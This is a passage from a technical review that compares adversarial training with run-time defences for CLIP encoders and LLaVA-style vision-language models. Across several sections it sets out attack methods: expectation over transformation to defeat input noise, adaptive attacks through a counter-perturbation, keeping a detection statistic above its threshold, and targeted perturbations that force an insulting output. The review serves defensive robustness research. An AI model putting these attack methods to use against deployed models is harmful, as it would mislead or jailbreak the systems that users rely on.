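But the example shows only that a fragile encoder has to change, not that it has to be robust before training starts. AdPO starts from ordinary CLIP and succeeds, using a loss that depends on a language model's output. Liu and colleagues also tried what they call direct adversarial training, apparently on VQAv2 at 2/255. Clean accuracy fell to 66.3%, but accuracy under attack was 42.2%, compared with 2.9% for ordinary CLIP. Full fine-tuning, which presumably updated the language model as well, gave 72.3% clean accuracy and 50.4% under attack. Neither model collapsed, so calling a robust encoder a "strict prerequisite" goes too far. Malik and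 colleagues tested ordinary CLIP only with a frozen encoder, so their result is good evidence only for that case.

Other features of their training may have contributed:

- **Attack steps.** Three steps may be too few to teach resistance to a stronger attack. Varying the number made little difference with the robust encoder, but nobody reports the same test with ordinary CLIP. More steps would also make the two embeddings in the example easier to confuse, so they seem an unlikely cure.
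- **Amount of training.** Using attacked images in both stages raised ordinary CLIP's clean caption average from 54.8 to 60.8, and its score under APGD at 4/255 from 3.3 to 4.9. More training of this kind therefore helps a little, but the model is still almost defenceless.
- **No clean images.** The objective contains only attacked images. A model with a fragile encoder then never practises on normal embeddings, which could explain much of the clean loss. Mixing in clean images would be a simple test, and AdPO's first loss already includes them.

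The language model's limited freedom to adapt is another possible cause, because Malik and colleagues trained it only with LoRA.

### A second study of the same training

Malik and colleagues cite a concurrent study that found the same failure, *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). It mentions that adversarial instruction tuning with ordinary CLIP produced "a completely crashed model" but gives no scores, so it isn't clear whether the model lost half of its clean performance, as in the later study, or all of it.

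This evidence is only partly independent. The two groups share no authors and ran their own experiments, but both used LLaVA-1.5's training recipe with LoRA, and three attack steps at 4/255 were the standard setting in one study and one of two settings in the other. A flaw in that recipe could have caused both failures. The successes are more closely linked, because Wang and Xie also helped develop the AdvXL encoders that Malik and colleagues used.

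Wang and colleagues trained their own robust encoder, ΔCLIP, on about 5.8 billion adversarially perturbed samples of web images with text. They put it into LLaVA and compared instruction tuning on clean images with instruction tuning on attacked ones, then tested the results with the staged attack from *Robust CLIP*.

| Images in instruction tuning | COCO, clean | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean (%) | VQAv2, 8/255 (%) |
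|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 120.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 41.1 |
| Attacked at 4/255, three steps | 116.6 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 43.9 |
| Attacked at 8/255, five steps | 108.6 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 52.4 |

Training at 4/255 again brought a small gain under attack and a small loss on clean images. Training with stronger attacks raised VQAv2 accuracy at 8/255 by 11.3 percentage points but the COCO score by only 4.9, and it lowered the clean COCO score by 11.5. The gain may be larger on VQAv2 because the language model learnt to rely on the question when the image looked unreliable, which it can't do with a caption prompt. Testing the trained models with a blank image would show how much of the gain comes from better use of the picture, but neither study reports such a test.

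These models also improved even though their encoder changed during training, which seems to contradict Malik and colleagues' result. The likely reason is that the encoder changed slowly, since Wang and colleagues set its learning rate to a twentieth of the base rate. They didn't test a frozen encoder, which might have done even better. If they used the same learning rate with ordinary CLIP, letting a fragile encoder change slowly is not enough to prevent the failure.

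The training had a clearer effect on targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues used perturbations of up to 16/255 on ten images to try to make LLaVA produce an insulting sentence. They succeeded on nine images when LLaVA had been trained on clean images, on five after adversarial training at 4/255 and on none after adversarial training at 8/255. Ten images are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the direction is plausible. Some of the perturbations computed on the adversarially trained models contained parts of the target text in visible letters, so the attack partly resembled a typographic one.

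Most of the protection still came from the encoder. Under attacks of size 8/255, LLaVA scored 2.6 on COCO with ordinary CLIP and 76.4 with ΔCLIP, before any adversarial instruction tuning. Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs, while the stronger version of instruction tuning took a day and a half on 32 ordinary GPUs. A developer who can download a robust encoder only has to do the instruction tuning.

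## Can defences applied at run time replace robust training?

A run-time defence changes the image or the prompt just before the model processes it, without changing the model's weights. Some of these defences are as accurate under attack as certain adversarially trained encoders, and lose less accuracy on clean images. But their best results come from tests in which the attacker didn't know about the defence or made only limited use of that knowledge. The evidence so far supports using them alongside robust training rather than in place of it.

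Run-time defences are appealing because they require no retraining. Training ΔCLIP took a week on a large cluster, and FARE's clean accuracy fell by 6 to 12 percentage points on datasets outside ImageNet. By contrast, anyone who runs a finished model can add random noise to an incoming image with a line of code.

### Noise in front of LLaVA

Malik and colleagues added uniform or Gaussian noise to images before LLaVA processed them. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, performance under attack rose from near zero to a level they describe as comparable with robust models, and clean performance hardly changed. That description is imprecise because robust models' scores vary widely. Under the staged attack at 8/255, LLaVA's average caption score was 11.2 with Sim-CLIP and 41.6 with AdvXLCLIP-L.

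They also measured how noise affects the image features after LLaVA's projector. With ordinary CLIP, noise raised the similarity between attacked and clean features from 0.53 to 0.71, reducing the angle between them from about 58 to 45 degrees. With their adversarially trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95, and noise had almost no effect. Noise therefore reverses only part of the change an attack makes to the features, while a robust encoder prevents most of it, although a partial reversal may be enough to recover a caption.

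Noise wouldn't help if CLIP were linear, like the toy score from the start of this report. Uniform noise of up to 16/255 typically shifts that score by only 0.014, while an attack at 4/255 shifts it by 2.36, so the noise would leave the attack intact. Since noise does help CLIP, its response to these attacks must depend on fairly exact pixel values. Malik and colleagues similarly think an attack pushes the features into a region that ordinary pictures rarely reach, where the features are unstable, so noise moves them a long way and partly back towards their clean values.

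### An attacker who expects the noise

If a perturbation works only at exact pixel values, an attacker who expects noise can look for one that doesn't. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in 2018. Instead of raising the loss on one image, the attacker raises the average loss over K randomly changed copies:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(x+\delta+n_k)$$

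Here $n_k$ is the noise in copy k, and the attacker draws new noise at every step. In a made-up example, one perturbation produces a loss of 10 without noise and 2 with it, while another produces a loss of 6 without noise and 5 with it. An attacker using an ordinary attack would choose the first, but one using EOT would choose the second because it does more damage to the model as the user runs it, with noise.

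Malik and colleagues combined EOT with their staged attack and chose a noise range that covered the one used by the defence. Noise still improved LLaVA's performance substantially. This is much better evidence than a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, but they state that the gain does not extend to "fully white-box adaptive adversaries", and they present noise as a practical defence when the attacker's knowledge is limited.

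They don't define this stronger attacker, and their EOT attacker already had the model's weights and knew that noise was coming. The difference must lie in how thoroughly the attacker uses that knowledge:

- **Averaging.** The average over K copies is only an estimate of the true average, and its random error shrinks with the square root of K. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. An attack with too few copies follows a noisy gradient and may fail even though a good perturbation exists.
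- **Iterations.** Even without noise to overcome, targeted attacks on LLaVA at 2/255 needed far more than 500 iterations to succeed every time. An attack that also has to average over noise probably needs more still.
- **The exact defence.** An attacker who knows the distribution of the noise can train against precisely that distribution. If the software reuses the same random numbers, the attacker can compute the exact noisy image that the model will receive, and the noise no longer protects anything.

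Drawing new noise for each query also gives the attacker repeated chances. If an attacked image misleads the model on 20% of noise draws and the user asks about it five times, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 67%, assuming the draws are independent. A robust encoder without noise computes the same features for an image every time.

### Attacking the attack

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) proposes a defence that adds a perturbation to the incoming image x. The user doesn't know the correct label, but can use the attacker's pushing attack to move x's embedding away from its current position, with a budget of 4/255. If x has been attacked, its embedding is already in the wrong place, and this may bring it closer to where it belongs. If x is clean, the push does harm, so the defence needs a way to tell attacked images from clean ones.

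Xing and colleagues found one in how the embedding reacts to small random noise n. They measure the relative movement

$$\tau=\frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

Random noise moved the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones, which the researchers call "false stability". The defence therefore adds random noise first and computes τ, the distance the embedding moves divided by its original length. If τ is at least 0.2, the defence classifies the noisy image. If τ is lower, it builds a counter-perturbation by taking a few steps of PGD and averaging the perturbations from all the steps, with more weight on the later ones. For an embedding of length 10, a movement of 2.5 gives τ = 0.25 and no counter-perturbation, while a movement of 1.5 gives τ = 0.15 and triggers one.

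Xing and colleagues found that attacked images were unusually stable under small noise. This false stability seems to contradict Malik and colleagues, who found that noise moves attacked features more than clean ones. The size of the noise probably explains the difference, since the attacked images' embeddings began to move disproportionately in the first study as the noise grew. Xing and colleagues argue that attacked images are stable because PGD follows the few directions in which the encoder is most sensitive, and random noise hardly moves an image along them. This explanation is weaker than the measurement, because random noise hardly moves a clean image along those directions either.

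The defence was compared with several others on 16 classification datasets, under a ten-step PGD attack. The attacker had the encoder's weights but did not know about any run-time defence.

| Defence | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Random noise of up to 4/255 | 61.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Combining nine flipped or cropped views | 61.8 | 33.3 | 7.8 |
| Counter-perturbation, two steps | 59.8 | 39.2 | – |
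| Counter-perturbation, five steps | 56.0 | – | 20.6 |
| FARE, trained at 1/255 | 51.0 | 20.0 | 1.5 |
| PMG-AFT, trained at 1/255 | 42.3 | 28.8 | 7.0 |

Noise of up to 4/255 had almost no effect here, unlike the noise added to LLaVA's input. Malik and colleagues describe their transformations as strong, which fits the finding that attacked images become unstable only under larger noise. Combining several views worked much better, but its accuracy at 1/255 had a standard deviation of about four points between runs.

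The counter-perturbation beat both adversarially trained encoders in the table, but the comparison favours it in two ways. The attacker had the encoders' weights, which make up the whole defence in a fine-tuned encoder, but knew nothing about the counter-perturbation. Xing and colleagues also trained the encoders on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, with only two attack steps per image, so they were weak examples of adversarial training.

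The average also understates the loss on clean images, because it includes a dataset of satellite pictures on which clean accuracy rose from 42.6% to 53.2%. Random noise alone produced the same gain, so the counter-perturbation contributed nothing to it. Without this dataset, the average clean loss is 2.6 points with two steps instead of 1.8, and 6.6 with five steps instead of 5.5. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. A user who doesn't know how strong an attack will be has to choose the number of steps in advance, and Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three.

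The threshold for τ involves a similar choice between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced clean accuracy from 61.5% to 47.8% but increased accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 18.1% to 44.5%.

The defence also moves computation from training to inference. By a rough count, two steps take six passes through the encoder for each image that triggers them, and five steps take twelve, while a robust encoder needs one. For a service that handles millions of images, the extra passes could eventually use more compute than fine-tuning. They would matter less in LLaVA, because the language model accounts for most of the computation.

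### Would it survive an attacker who knows?

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks have circumvented earlier run-time defences, and their appendix describes how an attacker might break theirs. If c(x) is the counter-perturbation that the defence computes for image x, the attacker includes it in the objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(x+\delta+c(x+\delta)\big)$$

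The attacker cannot easily differentiate through c, because it is itself the result of an optimisation. Xing and colleagues suggest approximating c by a single gradient step, which the attacker can differentiate through. They give no results for this attack, so the 39.2% and 20.6% apply only to an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

The counter-perturbation starts only if τ is below 0.2, so a simpler attack may be to look for a perturbation that misleads CLIP and keeps τ above that threshold. The defence would then add only random noise, which left accuracy at 3.9%. Testing is needed to show whether such perturbations exist for most images, but the attacker has the encoder and can compute τ.

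Xing and colleagues also applied the counter-perturbation to encoders that were already adversarially trained. At 1/255, it raised FARE's robust accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9% and TeCoA's from 26.5% to 29.1%, and lowered clean accuracy by about one point or less. They attribute the small gain for TeCoA to its lower sensitivity to pixel changes, which limits the effect of the counter-perturbation.

On these figures, FARE with the counter-perturbation does worse than ordinary CLIP with it (39.2%). That order could easily reverse against an attacker who knows about the defence. If the attacker could cancel the counter-perturbation completely, ordinary CLIP would fall back to about 3% and FARE to about 20%. An operator who is unsure what attackers know therefore has a reason to use FARE with the counter-perturbation, despite its lower score in this test.

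### Cleaning the image with a generative model

Purification uses a second model to rebuild the image before the encoder processes it. The usual choice is a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. The defence first mixes the incoming image with Gaussian noise n,

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,n$$

and then has the diffusion model remove the noise. The smaller $a_t$ is, the more noise goes in. The noise drowns the perturbation δ, and the model fills in what a natural picture would probably contain.

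The noise must be strong enough to hide the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the picture. At $a_t=0.9$, its standard deviation is about 0.32 on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, or 81/255. That is about twenty times a perturbation of 4/255, but it also hides small lettering and faint textures. The diffusion model will replace these with plausible details that may not match the original. Accuracy is therefore likely to fall more on questions about writing in a picture than on questions about its main object.

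According to Malik and colleagues, earlier researchers applied purification to jailbreak images for vision-language models. It suits this case because users jailbreaking their own assistant can use large perturbations, which FARE resists poorly. But the service must run the diffusion model on every uploaded image, usually for many steps. An attacker who has the diffusion model's weights can also include it in the attack. This takes a lot of memory, because the attack must backpropagate through all those steps, and it also requires averaging gradients over the random noise (EOT). An attack run with too little compute may therefore fail and make purification look stronger than it is.

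### Changing the prompt

The defence that needs the least computation adds text to the prompt and leaves the image unchanged. In 2024, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues reported that such additions made models with ordinary encoders more robust, but they tested only against a single run of APGD. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. They told the model that the image might have been attacked, told it that the image had certainly been attacked, or put random characters or sentences before the question.

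All four changes brought only marginal gains in captioning with ordinary CLIP, but they helped more with a robust encoder. This makes sense if a warning can make a language model more careful but can't restore information the encoder has lost. The descriptions that Cui and colleagues added to their prompts fit the same pattern, since they seemed to protect LLaVA mainly because the attack was weak.

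R-TPT (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a prompt defence for CLIP classifiers, tunes the prompt separately for each incoming image, which changes the text embeddings that CLIP compares with the image. LLaVA does not use those embeddings, so a gain in classification would not automatically carry over to its captions.

### Images prepared on other models

In a transferred attack, an attacker without access to the victim model can't adapt to its run-time defence in detail. But attackers already vary the image to make their perturbations transfer, which partly prepares the attack for a defence that alters the image. Jia and colleagues average their gradients over copies with different brightness and colour balance, which is EOT applied to photographic changes instead of noise. Even after a median filter, their attack succeeded on about 60% of pairs.

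Results from robust encoders suggest what a run-time defence would have to match. Malik and colleagues computed perturbations of up to 16/255 on five public encoders, including three versions of CLIP and SigLIP, and asked LLaVA to describe 100 attacked images. With the two AdvXLCLIP encoders, LLaVA named the main object correctly about 10 to 12 percentage points more often than with the nearest older robust encoder. That is a difference of only ten or so images, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Testing ordinary CLIP with noise or purification on the same images would compare the two approaches directly.

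### Noise with a proof

An attacker can always look for a better attack on the defences above. Randomised smoothing rules out every attack up to a certain size, including attacks by someone who knows the defence completely. Instead of classifying one noisy copy of an image, it classifies many and returns the label with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability of at least p > 0.5 on a noisy copy, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

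$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee rests on the fact that a short perturbation barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change the votes very much.

If σ = 0.25 and CLIP labels 930 of 1,000 noisy copies "horse", the observed share of 0.93 may be higher than p by chance. The procedure therefore uses a lower confidence bound for p, here about 0.90 at 99.9% confidence. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)$ is 1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

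This radius is hard to compare with the budgets in the rest of this report because it limits the total length of the perturbation, while those budgets limit the change to each value. If all 150,528 colour values change by ε, the perturbation has a length of √150,528 × ε, or 388ε, so a radius of 0.32 covers a uniform change of only 0.2/255. It also covers changes of 4/255 to about 400 of the values if the rest stay the same.

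Guaranteeing the label against any perturbation of up to 1/255 requires a radius of 1.52. With σ = 0.25, this means that fewer than one noisy copy in a billion could receive a different label. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies gives a radius of only 0.80, because the procedure can't rule out rare exceptions it didn't draw. With σ = 1, about 94% of the votes would be enough, but the typical noise would be as large as the difference between black and white. An encoder that never trained on such noise would probably recognise little in the picture. Even the ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained on noise of this strength labelled only about 44% of images correctly.

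A denoising model can clean each noisy copy before CLIP classifies it, so that CLIP receives images more like those it was trained on. The proof still holds because the denoiser and CLIP together count as one classifier. This would give purification a guarantee that it doesn't have when it processes the image only once.

Smoothing is harder to apply to a vision-language model. Captions can't be counted directly as votes, because even correct ones differ in wording. An operator could instead count the model's answers to a yes-or-no question, or how often its output has a given property, such as containing a web link. Each vote requires a full run of the model. If one run takes a second, 1,000 votes take almost 17 minutes on a machine that handles them one at a time.
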